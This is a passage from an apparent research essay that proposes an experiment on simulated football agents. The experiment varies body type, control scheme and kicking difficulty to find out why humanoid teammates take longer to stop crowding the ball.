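Researchers could compare the two games by measuring the share of time in which exactly one teammate is in its own half, since Capture-the-Flag maps also have two sides. An idle player could inflate this measure, so researchers would need to combine it with the motionless-dummy test.

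Human opponents provide a common standard for judging teamwork in some video games, but not in humanoid football. Liu and colleagues rated their humanoid players against 13 trained agents because, as they point out, people have no natural way to control a body with 56 joints.

### An experiment that would isolate the body

None of the studies compared here changes only the controls or only the body. The football environment that Liu and colleagues released supports both the simple body and the humanoid, so it would be a good place to do this. Researchers could train five kinds of team:

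| Body | Controls | How players kick | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | continuous | physically | none |
| Simple | 512 discrete actions | physically | type of control |
| Simple | continuous | with a command | difficulty of kicking |
| Humanoid | continuous | physically | body |
| Humanoid | continuous | with a command | body and difficulty of kicking |

With the command, a player would still have to run up to the ball and choose a direction, but the simulator would then send the ball that way with a fixed accuracy.

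All five versions should use the same algorithm, critic, rewards, collision rules, time per decision and method of choosing teammates from the population. The pitch should be larger for faster bodies, so that every player takes the same time to cross it. Otherwise, a slow player might stay upfield just because the ball is too far away to chase.

Every player should also practise alone until it meets the same standard. For example, it might have to reach the ball within a few seconds and, if it kicks physically, hit a target with half its kicks. It should then start matches with the network it trained in practice, which the humanoids in the original study did not do. Researchers would record how much match time passes before teammates stop crowding the ball, and report practice time separately.

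If the humanoid body delays teamwork only because it is hard to control, equally skilled humanoids and simple players should stop crowding after about the same match time. If the humanoids still take longer, something else about their bodies must matter, such as how slowly they turn or how long they take to get up. If a kick command shortens the crowding for both bodies, the difficulty of passing is part of the explanation. A difference between the two teams of simple players that kick physically would show that the type of control matters.

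Each version would need several separately trained populations, because the results of a single run could easily be misleading. The amount of training might still be manageable, because the original humanoids began to spread out after about a day of match training, although their full training took six weeks.
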